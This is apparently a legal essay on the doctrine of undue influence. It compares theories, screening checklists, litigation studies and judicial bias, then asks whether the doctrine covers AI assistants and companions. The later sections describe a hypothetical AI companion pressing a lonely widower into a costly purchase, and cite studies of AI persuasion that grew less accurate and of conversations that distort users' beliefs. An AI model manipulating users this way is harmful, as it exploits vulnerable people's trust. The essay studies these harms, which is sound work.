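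A judge who took this view in *Hammond* would ask what a good neighbour would have done when a sick man offered her all his investments. She would probably have told him what they were worth, asked what he would live on, and urged him to talk to someone else. Mrs Osborn testified that she would never have left Mr Pritler in need, and that she still thought of the money as his. Her kindness does not answer the objection, because he had no legal right to the money once the cheques cleared. This reading also makes sense of Lord Nicholls's phrase about preferring one's own interests, since a person can do that without noticing.

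*Allcard* is a harder case for Chen-Wishart's theory. Miss Skinner faithfully followed the norms of the sisterhood, and those norms kept Miss Allcard from getting advice. To rule against Miss Skinner, a judge has to impose a standard from outside the relationship. Lord Justice Bowen imposed one when he said that a person with religious authority could keep a follower's gift only if the follower had "full and free opportunity" to seek advice outside. That is a good rule, but it came from the judge's view of what religious authority ought to permit. Other judges might reach different views about a pastor, a carer or a husband, so this theory is the least predictable of the three.

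Angela Wu's case is also awkward for Chen-Wishart's account, because Angela received her parents' home while living abroad and did nothing to her father. Chen-Wishart's defenders could answer that Angela's mother broke the norms of the marriage, and that Angela has no good claim to keep the home because she paid nothing for it.

On balance, Chen-Wishart's theory fits the English cases best. It explains both the cases in which judges did not blame the recipient and judges' references to abuse, but it does not explain Patten's insistence that there must be a conscious wrong.

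### What turns on the choice

Suppose a widow leaves every financial decision to her accountant. He sincerely believes that his own new company is a sound investment, and he sells her shares in it at a fair price. The shares cost most of her savings, and she signs without asking questions. The company fails, and she asks a court to undo the sale.

| Theory | Does his honesty save him? | Does the fair price save him? | What the court mainly examines |
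|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired consent (Birks and Chin) | No, if she was excessively dependent on him | No | Whether she could judge for herself |
| Disloyalty (Bigwood) | No, unless he proves that her decision was free and informed | No | His position, what he gained and what he told her |
| Relationship norms (Chen-Wishart) | No, if he failed to look after her interests | Not by itself, but it is some evidence that he did look after them | What he did, compared with what she trusted him to do |
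| Conscious wrongdoing (Patten) | Yes | Usually, because it suggests he was honest | What he knew and intended |

Under any of the first three, then, a well-meaning adviser can lose, and a fair price is not a complete defence. Sheehan thinks a claimant should be able to undo even a fair bargain if it resulted from the other party's influence. The price still matters as evidence of whether the transaction calls for explanation. This investment probably does, because people do not ordinarily put most of their savings into their accountant's new company, even at a fair price. Some American courts also require the fiduciary to prove fairness. In *Martinelli v Bridgeport Roman Catholic Diocesan Corp* (1999), which Bigwood cites, a court applying Connecticut law said that a fiduciary who profits must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the arrangement was fair and that he had not taken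 advantage of his influence.

The theories differ most over whose mind a court has to understand. Birks and Chin focus entirely on the mind of the weaker party, who may be dead, confused or still devoted to the person who influenced her. Boyle (2024), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, considers this too subjective and proposes that courts stop examining the influenced person's state of mind. Claimants would then not have to prove their own weakness. But the stronger party's conduct may reveal very little. Mrs Osborn, for example, politely said nothing the first few times Mr Pritler mentioned giving her a gift.

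### When nobody can read the stronger party's intentions

Sometimes a court can learn nothing reliable about what the stronger party intended. They may have died or be a very good liar. The same would be true of a superintelligent AI's intentions, even assuming it had any.

If the law required conscious wrongdoing, the weaker party could win only if a judge inferred bad intent from outward facts. Judges can do this with people because they know roughly how people behave when tempted, but they have no such experience of an AI. Birks and Chin avoid this problem by not considering the stronger party's intentions. But their theory then depends entirely on detecting impaired judgment in the weaker party, who may not notice the impairment herself.

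Chen-Wishart wants the court to compare what the stronger party did with what the relationship required. A judge can often check whether the stronger party disclosed the relevant facts, encouraged outside advice and allowed enough time. These checks are useful, but a stronger party could pass them all and still steer the decision by other means.

Bigwood's theory gives the clearest answer because he designed it for cases in which outsiders cannot discover what happened. The stronger party must prove that the decision was free and well informed, and cannot do so just by showing that nobody has found any sign of influence. An honest party who cannot prove this will lose. The theory also assumes that the court can recognise a benefit to the stronger party. That is easy when a neighbour receives £297,005, but much harder when nobody knows what the stronger party wants.

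## How well do courts and screening tools detect undue influence?

Whichever theory a court adopts, it can rarely observe the influence directly, so it relies on outward signs. American judges, legislators and clinicians have listed these signs, and two law professors have traced how undue influence claims end in California. None of this work shows how often anyone identifies undue influence correctly.

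### Signs of excessive pressure

On 10 June 1964, police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on criminal charges of homosexual activity. According to his complaint, he had just been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for 40 hours, when the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him and that he should resign at once, without waiting to see a lawyer. If he refused, they said, the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest, but if he agreed, it would keep the matter quiet and he could still find teaching work elsewhere. He signed on 11 June. The charges were dismissed in July, but the district would not take him back, and he sued.

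The trial court dismissed his complaint. Justice Fleming (1966), in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, restored it on appeal. Fleming found no duress, because the officials had threatened only to do what the law required of them. He found no confidential relationship either, since an employer and an employee who are negotiating a departure can each be expected to look after themselves. But he held that undue influence can also consist of excessive pressure on someone who is vulnerable, even for a short time. He listed seven features and said that several of them usually appear together in such cases:

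1. The stronger side raises the transaction at an odd or unsuitable time.
2. The parties complete it in an unusual place.
3. The stronger side insists on finishing immediately.
4. It dwells on the terrible consequences of delay.
5. Several people work on one person.
6. The weaker party has no outside adviser.
7. The stronger side says there is no time to consult one.

Fleming did not say how many features were enough or how much each should count. He did describe a fair approach, in which the superintendent would have waited a day or two, called Odorizzi to his office during working hours, explained the law and the option of resigning, told him he was free to see a lawyer, and let him decide overnight.

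*Odorizzi* is not evidence that the list works, because the court assumed the allegations were true and decided only that they could go to trial.

The list suits sudden, high-pressure persuasion. In one of Fleming's examples, a broker and four companions woke a landowner at one in the morning and told her that an airport deal would fall through unless she signed a commission agreement immediately. The list is much less useful for slow influence. Miss Allcard gave away her fortune over about three years, and the only feature that clearly fits her case is the lack of outside advice. The list can also cast suspicion on innocent gifts. A dying man in hospital may give his savings to an old friend at an odd time, in an unusual place, in a hurry and without a lawyer.

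California's legislature later adopted a broader list, in effect since January 2014. Section 15610.70 of the state's Welfare and Institutions Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025), defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity", and it requires courts to consider four factors.

| Factor | Examples of relevant evidence |
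|---|---|
| The victim's vulnerability | Illness, impaired thinking, distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew of it |
| The influencer's apparent authority | Being a relative, carer, doctor, lawyer, fiduciary or spiritual adviser |
| The influencer's tactics | Controlling medication, sleep, information or visitors; using affection or intimidation; acting in haste or secrecy |
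| The fairness of the result | Financial harm, a break with earlier intentions, or poor value in return |

The definition includes an unfair result, although that alone is not enough to prove undue influence. In English law, by contrast, a claimant who proves actual undue influence does not have to show any disadvantage.

The same definition covers wills, trusts and financial abuse of the elderly. According to *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016), an article for forensic psychiatrists, the project behind the law was expected to produce benchmarks or a rating system for deciding whether undue influence had occurred. The resulting law has no ratings and does not require any particular factor to be present, so it mainly affects what evidence a court will admit. This makes judges less likely to overlook something important, but two judges can still weigh the same four factors differently. For instance,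 the law lists affection as a tactic, but affection is also the most common innocent reason for a gift.

### Clinical checklists

Social workers and doctors use similar lists. Mary Joy Quinn and colleagues designed the *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016) for Adult Protective Services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults. The form has a section of tick-boxes for each of the four statutory factors. Staff tick everything that applies to the client and add examples. To develop it, Quinn's team reviewed earlier models, held focus groups with 33 people who worked in adult protection, interviewed six experts and administrators, and had 15 staff try out a draft. These are good ways to learn what experienced staff find suspicious, but they cannot show whether the suspicions are correct.

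The IDEAL model, which the psychiatrist Bennett Blum created, has five headings: isolation, dependency, emotional manipulation or exploitation of a vulnerability, acquiescence, and loss. A task force of the International Psychogeriatric Association, a body for specialists in the mental health of older people, agreed on a third list in *The wills of older people* (2008). It divides the "red flags" into three groups:

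- Social risk factors include dependency, isolation, family conflict and recent bereavement.
- Psychological and physical ones include dementia, depression, substance abuse, disability and a will made on a deathbed.
- Legal ones include an unnatural or uncharacteristic will and a beneficiary who arranged it.

Nobody has shown that any of these aids works. A tool is reliable if different people who apply it to the same case get the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Susceptibility to Undue Influence* (Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues, 2021) reported that no study had assessed the reliability or validity of the California tool or any other formal tool for undue influence. It also reported that researchers had not studied how common or important the individual red flags are, or which are necessary or sufficient.

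The psychogeriatric task force suggested that undue influence becomes more likely as the number of red flags rises. That is plausible, but a simple count can be misleading. The published lists include being over 75, being widowed and living alone, which describe many people whom nobody is manipulating. The flags also overlap, as the factors in *Rea v Rea* did.

Clinicians have standard tests for a patient's memory and attention, and for how much help the patient needs with washing, shopping and paying bills. The results bear on how easily the patient could be influenced, but not on whether anyone took advantage of that vulnerability. Herrmann and colleagues therefore advise medical experts to concentrate on susceptibility and leave the court to investigate whether anyone exploited it.

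The California tool's designers meant it to help protection staff screen current clients. It is among the handouts in the Academy for Professional Excellence's *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual* (2023), which California's Department of Social Services paid for. But on a web page about undue influence, one American expert witness describes typically applying the tool in hindsight to form an opinion for a court. *Assessing Undue Influence* cites a survey in which 84% of 119 probate judges called mental health experts' testimony on undue influence somewhat or extremely influential.

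Research on cults is a partial exception to the lack of testing. Steven Hassan's BITE model covers control of a person's behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions. *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2021) describes a 1,044-participant study designed to test how well the model identifies undue influence. The data came from an anonymous online survey, according to Psychiatric Times. Such a survey can show whether people who report one kind of control also report the others. However, it cannot establish what happened to them, and people who have not noticed manipulation will not report it.

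Researchers have done more testing on related problems. Weissberger, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*, pooled data on 1,281 people to examine a questionnaire about the risk of financial exploitation. They explain that researchers measure risk partly because exploitation itself is hard to measure: few people in any sample have experienced it, and those who have often fail to report it or report it inaccurately. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* makes the same point about fraud. A fraud victim can later discover that the investment never existed, but a victim of undue influence may die still believing that the gift was their own idea.

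### What happens to claims in California

The best evidence on how undue influence claims end is a 2024 study by two law professors, David Horton and Reid Weisbord, who summarised it in the ACTEC Foundation podcast *The New Undue Influence*. They chose California because it has strengthened the law more than other states have, and because its probate courts must approve most settlements, which puts the terms on record.

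Under the traditional rule, someone who obtains a legacy by undue influence has little to lose. If nobody sues, they keep the property, and if they lose in court, they mostly just give it back. Challengers usually have to pay their own lawyers whatever happens. California changed these incentives in three ways:

- Special presumptions of undue influence apply to bequests to certain people, such as carers and the lawyer who drafted the document. The challenger does not first have to prove that the relationship was one of trust.
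- A challenger can sue for undue influence as a form of elder abuse. This allows more people to sue and gives them longer to do it.
- Since a 2013 reform, a person who exerts undue influence in bad faith can owe double damages and the challenger's legal fees.

Other states have moved in the same direction. At least ten have extended their "slayer statutes", which stop murderers from inheriting from their victims, to people who financially exploit vulnerable adults, according to *After centuries of courtroom battles, states breathe new life into undue influence*, a summary by the law firm Robins Kaplan.

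Horton and Weisbord reviewed 6,817 probate and trust matters from Alameda and San Francisco counties and found 175 undue influence cases, about 2.6%. In 100 of those cases, the challenger used at least one of the newer statutes. They had expected more challengers to do so, because a lawyer only has to allege bad faith to ask for double damages, and it is hard to imagine someone exerting undue influence in good faith.

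Only nine of the 175 cases reached a verdict. Judges sitting without a jury decided eight of them, all in favour of the alleged influencer, and the challenger won the ninth. Courts awarded no challenger in the data set double damages or any of the other new remedies. Another 121 cases settled, and the professors could work out the terms of 57 settlements. For each one, they divided what the challenger received by what a complete victory at trial would have brought. Tom Simmons, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, reports that this share averaged 51.9% for challengers who used the newer statutes and 31.5% for those who relied only on the old rule. The difference was statistically significant.

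Simmons concludes that the new laws "are working". They may well be helping challengers get more money, but the comparison cannot prove even that, because lawyers chose which claims to bring under the newer statutes and may have picked those with the strongest evidence or the richest defendants. Those cases might have settled for more under the old rule too. The terms of the other 64 settlements are also missing and could differ from the ones on record.

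Even if the statutes did cause the larger settlements, that would not make the outcomes more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a challenger has a 30% chance of recovering $200,000, so the claim is worth $60,000 before costs. If winning would bring double damages, the claim is worth $120,000, although the evidence of undue influence is the same. The carer then has more reason to settle, whether innocent or guilty.

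Two studies of San Francisco cases make it less likely that most will contests are baseless claims filed to extract a quick payment, as critics often suspect. *Trust Litigation* (Horton, Weisbord and Ryan, 2026) examined 640 contested trust petitions and found that few petitioners settled quickly or for a tiny fraction of their claim. *Probate Litigation*, an earlier study of 443 estates, found that will contests often settle for a high share of what the challenger wanted. But about three-quarters of the trust disputes arose from how a trustee had managed the property, and people also pay substantial settlements to avoid a costly and painful trial.

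### Do courts favour families?

A court might also respond to the wrong signs. In *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom* (1996), Melanie Leslie argues that many American courts care as much about whether a will is morally proper as about what the testator wanted. In her view, they quietly impose a duty to provide for dependent spouses and blood relatives, and use undue influence as a pretext for overturning wills that breach it. A testator who favored a friend over her children would therefore need a reason that the court found acceptable. Ray Madoff went further in 1997, arguing that the purpose of the doctrine is to keep wealth in families.

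If they are right, courts are mistaking unconventional bequests for undue influence. An unusual bequest can still be evidence of undue influence, as Lord Justice Lindley's question about ordinary motives implies. The objection is that judges may base their idea of an ordinary motive more on their own families than on the testator's life. For example, a man might have had excellent reasons to leave everything to the man he had lived with for thirty years, but a judge might once have found those reasons unnatural.

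Spivack (2010) draws the most radical conclusion in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, and tests it on a case that seems to support the doctrine. In 1988 Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania who was largely estranged from her family. He visited every day, ran errands, and obtained power of attorney. She made a will, drafted by his second cousin, that left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. He used the power of attorney to transfer more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh ended up living in squalor. After she died, a court refused to uphold the will.

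Spivack points out that the doctrine did nothing for Lakatosh while Jacobs was taking her money. It benefited relatives who had neglected her, whereas Jacobs had at least kept her company for a time, and Lakatosh had called him an "angel of mercy". Spivack also thinks the will could have failed on other grounds. She would accept an occasional win for someone like Jacobs in order to end the injustices that the doctrine causes elsewhere. Her first point is a strong argument for protecting people earlier, but a weaker one for abolishing the doctrine, because someone planning to exploit a lonely person would then have one less reason to hold back.

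Horton and Weisbord looked for the bias and did not find it. Challengers related to the deceased did no better than unrelated ones. Marriage did not protect beneficiaries from suspicion either, since challengers in four cases accused a surviving spouse of undue influence and called the marriage a sham. Two of the weddings were secret, and one took place less than a week before the death.

The study contains only nine verdicts, too few to support Simmons's claim that it statistically disproves the charge that judges and juries favour families. Settlements give some indirect evidence, since lawyers bargain with a likely verdict in mind. But the cases come from two counties around San Francisco Bay, where an unmarried or same-sex partner may get a more sympathetic hearing than in most of the country. Leslie relied on published decisions from many states and earlier decades, so Simmons and Leslie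 could both be right about the courts they studied.

### Judges who see the same facts

Veena Murthy reported a different bias in 1997. She reviewed 266 appeals from 1986 to 1995, in which judges found undue influence in 61.8% of the cases about women's wills and 30.3% of those about men's. She thought the judges saw women as weak and easily led. But the cases may have differed in other ways. For example, more of the women may have been widows who depended on a carer.

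Researchers later ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They sent 827 probate judges in nine states short descriptions of two will contests, adapted from real cases. Half the judges received a version with the sexes of the testator and beneficiary reversed. Among the 117 who replied, the testator's sex made no significant difference. In the first case, 19.6% of judges found undue influence when the testator was a woman and 16.1% when the testator was a man. In the second, the figures were 61.5% and 65.6%.

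The judge's own sex seemed to matter more. Female judges were more likely than male judges to find undue influence overall, but only about 27 women replied, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The judges' reasons also showed hints of stereotyping. In the first case, those who found undue influence put more weight on frailty if the testator was a woman, and on suspicious circumstances if the testator was a man. Only 14% of the judges replied, and those who did may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study.

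The survey also gives a rare measure of how far judges agree. Undue influence was found by 17.8% of the judges in the first case and 64.2% in the second. Two of these judges picked at random would disagree about 29% of the time on the first case and 46% on the second. Whatever the right answers were, at least 17.8% of the judges were wrong about the first case and at least 35.8% about the second. The courts that had decided the real cases disagreed with most of the surveyed judges both times, finding undue influence in the first case but not in the second.

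These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement in real trials. A judge who hears witnesses for a week has far more evidence than one who reads a short summary. The nine states also have somewhat different rules, so two judges could disagree without either making a mistake.

Those rules can decide a case on their own. *Undue Influence* (Stankowski and Noffsinger, 2005) describes the Iowa case *Jackson v. Schrader* (2003), in which a mother had given large sums to the daughter she was close to and little to the one who had sued her three times. The favoured daughter had to rebut a presumption of undue influence. Under an earlier Iowa decision, she could do so only by proving, among other things, that her mother was not susceptible to influence and that she herself had no opportunity to exert it. The trial judge reasoned that a close relationship of trust always involves both susceptibility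 and opportunity, so nobody in her position could succeed. He ordered her to repay nearly $550,000. The Iowa Supreme Court replaced the test with one that required her to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that she had acted in good faith and that her mother had acted freely and with understanding. On the same evidence, the court let her keep nearly all the money.

The new test seems better, since a presumption that no one can rebut effectively bans gifts to trusted relatives. It will protect more honest children but also let more manipulative ones succeed, and nobody can say how many of each there are.

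### No record of who was manipulated

Researchers cannot measure how often courts and checklists wrongly find undue influence (false positives) or miss it (false negatives). Doctors can check a cancer screening test against biopsies, but no comparable independent record exists of who was in fact manipulated. The testator is dead, the beneficiary has a motive to lie, and a living giver may sincerely deny any influence. Researchers cannot use verdicts as the record, because they are trying to measure how accurate verdicts are.

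Horton and Weisbord's nine verdicts don't show how accurately the courts detected undue influence. The eight challengers who lost may all have been disappointed relatives with false suspicions, or they may all have been right but unable to prove it, and the verdicts are equally consistent with both. The other cases are even less informative. Settlements usually leave the question of influence undecided. Horton and Weisbord found no undue influence case in the remaining 6,642 matters, but some of those estates may have gone to people who manipulated the deceased so skilfully that nobody suspected it.

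Surveys of older people and nursing home staff do not establish how common undue influence is. Herrmann and colleagues cite a Canadian survey of more than 2,000 people in which 0.4% reported that someone had tried to influence them to change their will. That figure includes failed attempts and perhaps some legitimate persuasion, but leaves out people who did not notice they were being influenced. In an Irish study they also cite, more than 10% of nursing home staff said they had seen either a resident under undue pressure to change a will or a solicitor visiting a resident who lacked capacity. Several staff members may have seen the same incident, so the study does not show what share of residents were affected.

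Even a good checklist would be hard to interpret without a reliable estimate of how common manipulation is. Suppose a tool correctly flags 90% of manipulated people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, figures that are invented and probably generous. If 0.4% of 10,000 older people have been manipulated, the tool flags 36 of those 40 and 996 of the others, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. If protection staff use it on 10,000 clients, 30% of whom have been manipulated, it flags 2,700 of those 3,000 and 700 of the others, so 79% of its alarms are correct. An expert who reports that a testator "screened positive" therefore tells the court very little unless the court also knows how often people in that testator's situation are manipulated.

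When judges or experts disagree, someone must be wrong, but they can also agree because they share a mistaken belief. For over a century, English judges could presume that a man had influence over his fiancée, and their agreement on that rule was no evidence that he did.

Researchers could test detection by manipulating some volunteers and not others, then asking judges or clinicians to tell them apart. This could measure how well people detect an hour of pressure over a small sum, but no ethics committee would let researchers isolate an elderly widow for two years to test whether a court would detect the influence.

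## Does the doctrine reach today's AI systems?

Judges developed the doctrine of undue influence in cases involving priests, parents, husbands and carers. People now also take advice from AI assistants and confide in AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) describe the concern this raises for private lawyers. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes humans have defined. Paterson and Bant write of undue influence "via AI", which suggests that the AI is a channel for somebody else's influence.

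The idea is older than today's chatbots. A 2018 post on Oxford Law Blogs suggested that courts might use the doctrine to limit the enforcement of consumer contracts made by algorithms. In 2020 Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead argued in the *Journal of Equity* (volume 14, part 3) that algorithms seem trustworthy, so people who rely on them risk giving up independent and informed decisions.

Suppose a lonely widower talks to an AI companion every night for two years. The company that runs it starts selling a lifetime membership for £60,000. The companion tells him how much it would mean to stay together, and he spends most of his savings on it. If a human friend had sold him something similar, his children could ask a court to presume undue influence. Because the companion is an AI, they face several further difficulties.

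### Who is the stronger party?

The widower cannot sue the companion, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. He could sue the company that runs the app (the deployer) or the company that trained the underlying model (the developer), if they are different.

Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, describe a disagreement about how to treat the software. Some scholars regard it as a mere tool, but Rizzi and Skead reply that people often give it a great deal of control. Others would treat it as an agent or even give it legal personality. But Paterson and Bant warned in earlier work that calling algorithms agents could shield businesses from liability for unexpected results.

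A court may not need to settle this. Angela Wu lost her parents' home because of her mother's influence, not her own. If the widower had given the company £60,000, a court could make the company return it on the same basis. But he bought a membership, so the company can say it gave him something in return. Still, it designed the companion and wrote the offer, so it could hardly claim to be an innocent outsider.

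The case is harder if the companion talks him into buying a flat at the market price from a stranger who knows nothing about the companion. A court would probably protect the sale, as the House of Lords protected Mrs Pitt's lender.

### Does trust in a machine count?

Lord Nicholls asked how much trust one person placed in another, whatever the type of relationship. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, doubts that the English doctrine of undue influence can cover AI manipulation at all. He focuses mainly on systems that profile people and covertly adjust what they see online.

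In one of his examples, a 45-year-old father sleeps badly but has always refused to take pills. A sleeping-pill company learns from his data that he spends money when he is worried about his baby's safety. He is also more likely to buy if the website is in English, his second language, and blue, his father's favourite colour. The company's system shows him real news stories about babies hurt in accidents because their parents were short of sleep. When his smartwatch records several nights of three hours' sleep just before a long drive with the baby, the system shows him an advertisement saying that a man must be strong to protect his family, and he buys the pills.

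Faraoni argues that the doctrine cannot help this man because he never perceived the system. The company learned his weaknesses from data, not through a relationship of trust, as a solicitor would.

That seems right for covert advertising, but the objection is much weaker against a claim about a chatbot. The widower knows his companion well and may have told it things he has told nobody else. He need not have noticed its influence, since the doctrine has always protected people who failed to notice.

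*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) argues that companies often gain users' trust through design choices that exploit cognitive biases, without showing that their chatbots deserve it. It suggests thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives the deploying organisation sets. Courts don't normally treat a salesperson as having a relationship of influence with customers, but they might if a customer had come to regard the salesperson as their closest friend.

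According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month, and a companion's ability to adapt to a user's personality may increase its influence. Even so, judges are unlikely to add companions to the list of protected relationships soon, because they base that list on common experience, and one user may chat for amusement while another depends on a companion for everything. The widower would so have to prove his own dependence, perhaps from the chat logs, which would be far better evidence than the courts had of what passed between Mr Pritler and Mrs Osborn.

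### What did the company gain?

The £60,000 membership plainly calls for explanation, but most of what companies gain from AI systems does not. Faraoni points out that if manipulation leads someone to buy a cheap product at a fair price, the doctrine offers no protection, because ordinary motives explain the purchase. The same is true of a £15 monthly subscription. A claimant might ask the court to consider many payments together, like Miss Allcard's gifts, which built up over several years, but most users will never spend enough for the total to call for explanation.

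The company may also gain only attention or data, which leaves a court with no transaction to undo. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* describes a hypothetical AI companion that gradually reinforces one ideology until the user's political views become more intolerant. This user may have lost more independence than the man with the sleeping pills, but he has no gift or contract to challenge.

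Faraoni would change contract law to cover small purchases. English courts ignore a person's motive for making a contract, and he wants them to treat a contract as invalid if computational manipulation created the motive. But ordinary advertisers also try to give people a motive to buy. A court would have to distinguish the wishes a system created from those it discovered, and the buyer may be unable to tell which are which.

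### What replaces intention?

Under Birks and Chin's impaired-consent theory, a court need not ask what an AI system intended. But a court that follows Lord Nicholls may want to find something like a state of mind in the system.

One option is to look at the programmer's state of mind, as the Singapore Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Cheong and Zou discuss. In 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine failed to update some of its systems, and as a result, trading software owned by a company called B2C2 sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price in 13 trades. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Most of the judges asked what B2C2's programmer knew, or ought to have known, between writing the software and the moment of each contract. They found no evidence that he had expected anyone to trade under such a mistake or had tried to exploit one, so the trades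 were valid.

This works for software that does exactly what a programmer told it to do, the kind the court was considering. A language model learns its behaviour from data, and perhaps nobody at the company foresaw that it would plead with a widower to stay. Judge Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood in the circumstances. A court could ask what an honest and reasonable adviser would have done after learning that the widower was about to spend his savings.

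A court could also infer a company's intentions from the way it operates, an approach Elise Bant calls "systems intentionality". According to Bant, two judges of the High Court of Australia cited her model in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a college that had removed checks protecting people from unsuitable enrolments. The claim rested on a statute against unconscionable conduct, which Cheong and Zou think could also deal with exploitative algorithms. In the widower's case, the court could examine what the company trained the companion to achieve, what it knew about lonely users, and which safeguards it chose to leave out, without having to find an engineer who wished him harm.

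Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that this is less of a departure than it seems. In their view, legal intent has never simply described what was in someone's mind, and courts routinely infer it or attribute it to companies to allocate responsibility. They are right that courts can decide these cases without a theory of machine minds.

### How much influence do these systems have?

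In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with AI models instructed to change their minds. The researchers measured how far participants' opinions moved, across 19 models and 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

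These results are most relevant to identifying the stronger party. Developers control the training and deployers usually write the instructions, so both can greatly alter how much a system influences people. The results also suggest that a company may not need the detailed personal profile in Faraoni's example to influence someone. They provide little evidence about relationships of influence, because participants had short conversations with systems they had no reason to depend on. Participants also only changed their opinions in a survey, which is much easier than handing over their savings.

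In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to check 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that an exchange might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates when people discussed relationships or how to live. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion.

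This study bears on the relationship of influence. Severe problems seem to be rare, which supports making claimants prove dependence case by case. But if a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 50,000 severe cases daily. The high ratings also suggest that users cannot be relied on to complain. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they usually could not tell what a user did afterwards or would have done without the AI, and a court would need to know both.

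### Fiduciary duties

If a court treats a company as a fiduciary, it can find the company in breach without identifying a suspicious transaction. For example, a trustee breaches her duty if she invests trust money in a business she personally profits from, even if the investment succeeds.

More than a decade ago Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to their users. The proposal shaped academic debate but never became law. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised it in 2019, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) summarises their main objections. Khan and Pozen argued that the conflict of interest is structural, because a social network that sells advertising makes more money the longer its users stay, and a duty to put them first would conflict with its main source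 of income. They also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across a huge platform, and feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger measures.

*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) explains the proposal's failure differently. Marks argues that fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, real delegation by the person relying on the fiduciary, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Platforms lacked these features, but companies now cultivate all three by routinely marketing AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions. In his view, a court should look at how a company markets and designs a system, what the system tells people about itself, and how they actually rely on it. The deployer would then owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system took on, and could not disclaim them in its terms of service. Marks thinks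 courts could begin imposing these duties without new legislation.

Marks builds partly on Ian Ayres and Balkin, who describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Instead of looking for a mental state, they would apply objective legal standards, including fiduciary standards when an AI performs a fiduciary's functions. Marks agrees, but says they assume an answer to the question of when an AI's relationship with a user is fiduciary.

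He explains well why someone might owe the widower loyalty. His argument is a weaker answer to Khan and Pozen, because a companion company funded by subscriptions also profits when users find it hard to leave.

Lange addresses that conflict directly. In his view, a developer becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act in the user's interest, and it can do this by designing an assistant that seems attentive and invites reliance. He assigns duties according to control, so whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in choosing them, and whoever monitors and revises the system owes care and good faith. The developer also owes a duty of candour, which requires it to tell users about important changes.

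Lange distinguishes three kinds of measurement that a developer might use to improve an assistant. Signals that track real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to users' interests, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the developer knows that they mislead but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures of engagement tied to revenue create a conflict from the start. The second kind matters because a developer who trained on the ratings that Sharma and colleagues reported might reward the conversations that most threaten users' independence.

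A developer must eliminate such a conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, keeping records of decisions, and allowing independent review. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks neutralising is unusually hard with AI, because the system may be optimised partly for engagement. A financial adviser's commission, by contrast, is separate from the advice. Following these rules could require some companies to abandon their business model.

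Lange also argues that a developer has a duty to find out about harm. A user who reads one exchange at a time is unlikely to notice that their beliefs have drifted over several months, but the developer can look for such patterns across many users. If the developer says monitoring would be too expensive, outsiders with no commercial tie to it should be able to inspect its data and costs and publish what they find. This resembles the shift of burden in undue influence, because the party with the information has to produce it. But Lange concedes that the developer would have to watch its users more closely, which would give it more power over them.

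The weakest part of the theory is the undertaking. Suppose the widower's app displays a notice saying "this is a program, not a friend", but the companion tells him every evening that it loves him. Lange and Marks would both give the notice little weight. I think they are right, but a court would still have to decide how much affection from a chatbot amounts to a promise of loyalty. Lange's account also applies only to extended use and excludes models that people run on their own computers. It concerns how companies should organise themselves rather than individual legal remedies, so on its own it would not return the £60,000.

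Erickson (2026) acknowledges in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that fiduciary duties do not currently extend to conversational AI. He expects critics to object that a tool cannot owe loyalty, and answers that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it. His proposed requirements include disclosure of conflicts. If payday lenders had funded a platform, its assistant would have to say so before advising anyone on a small-business loan. Disclosure would help a user who is merely uninformed, but it might do little for someone as attached as the widower. Ms Thorne signed her prenuptial agreement despite having an accurate account of it.

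### The European ban on manipulation

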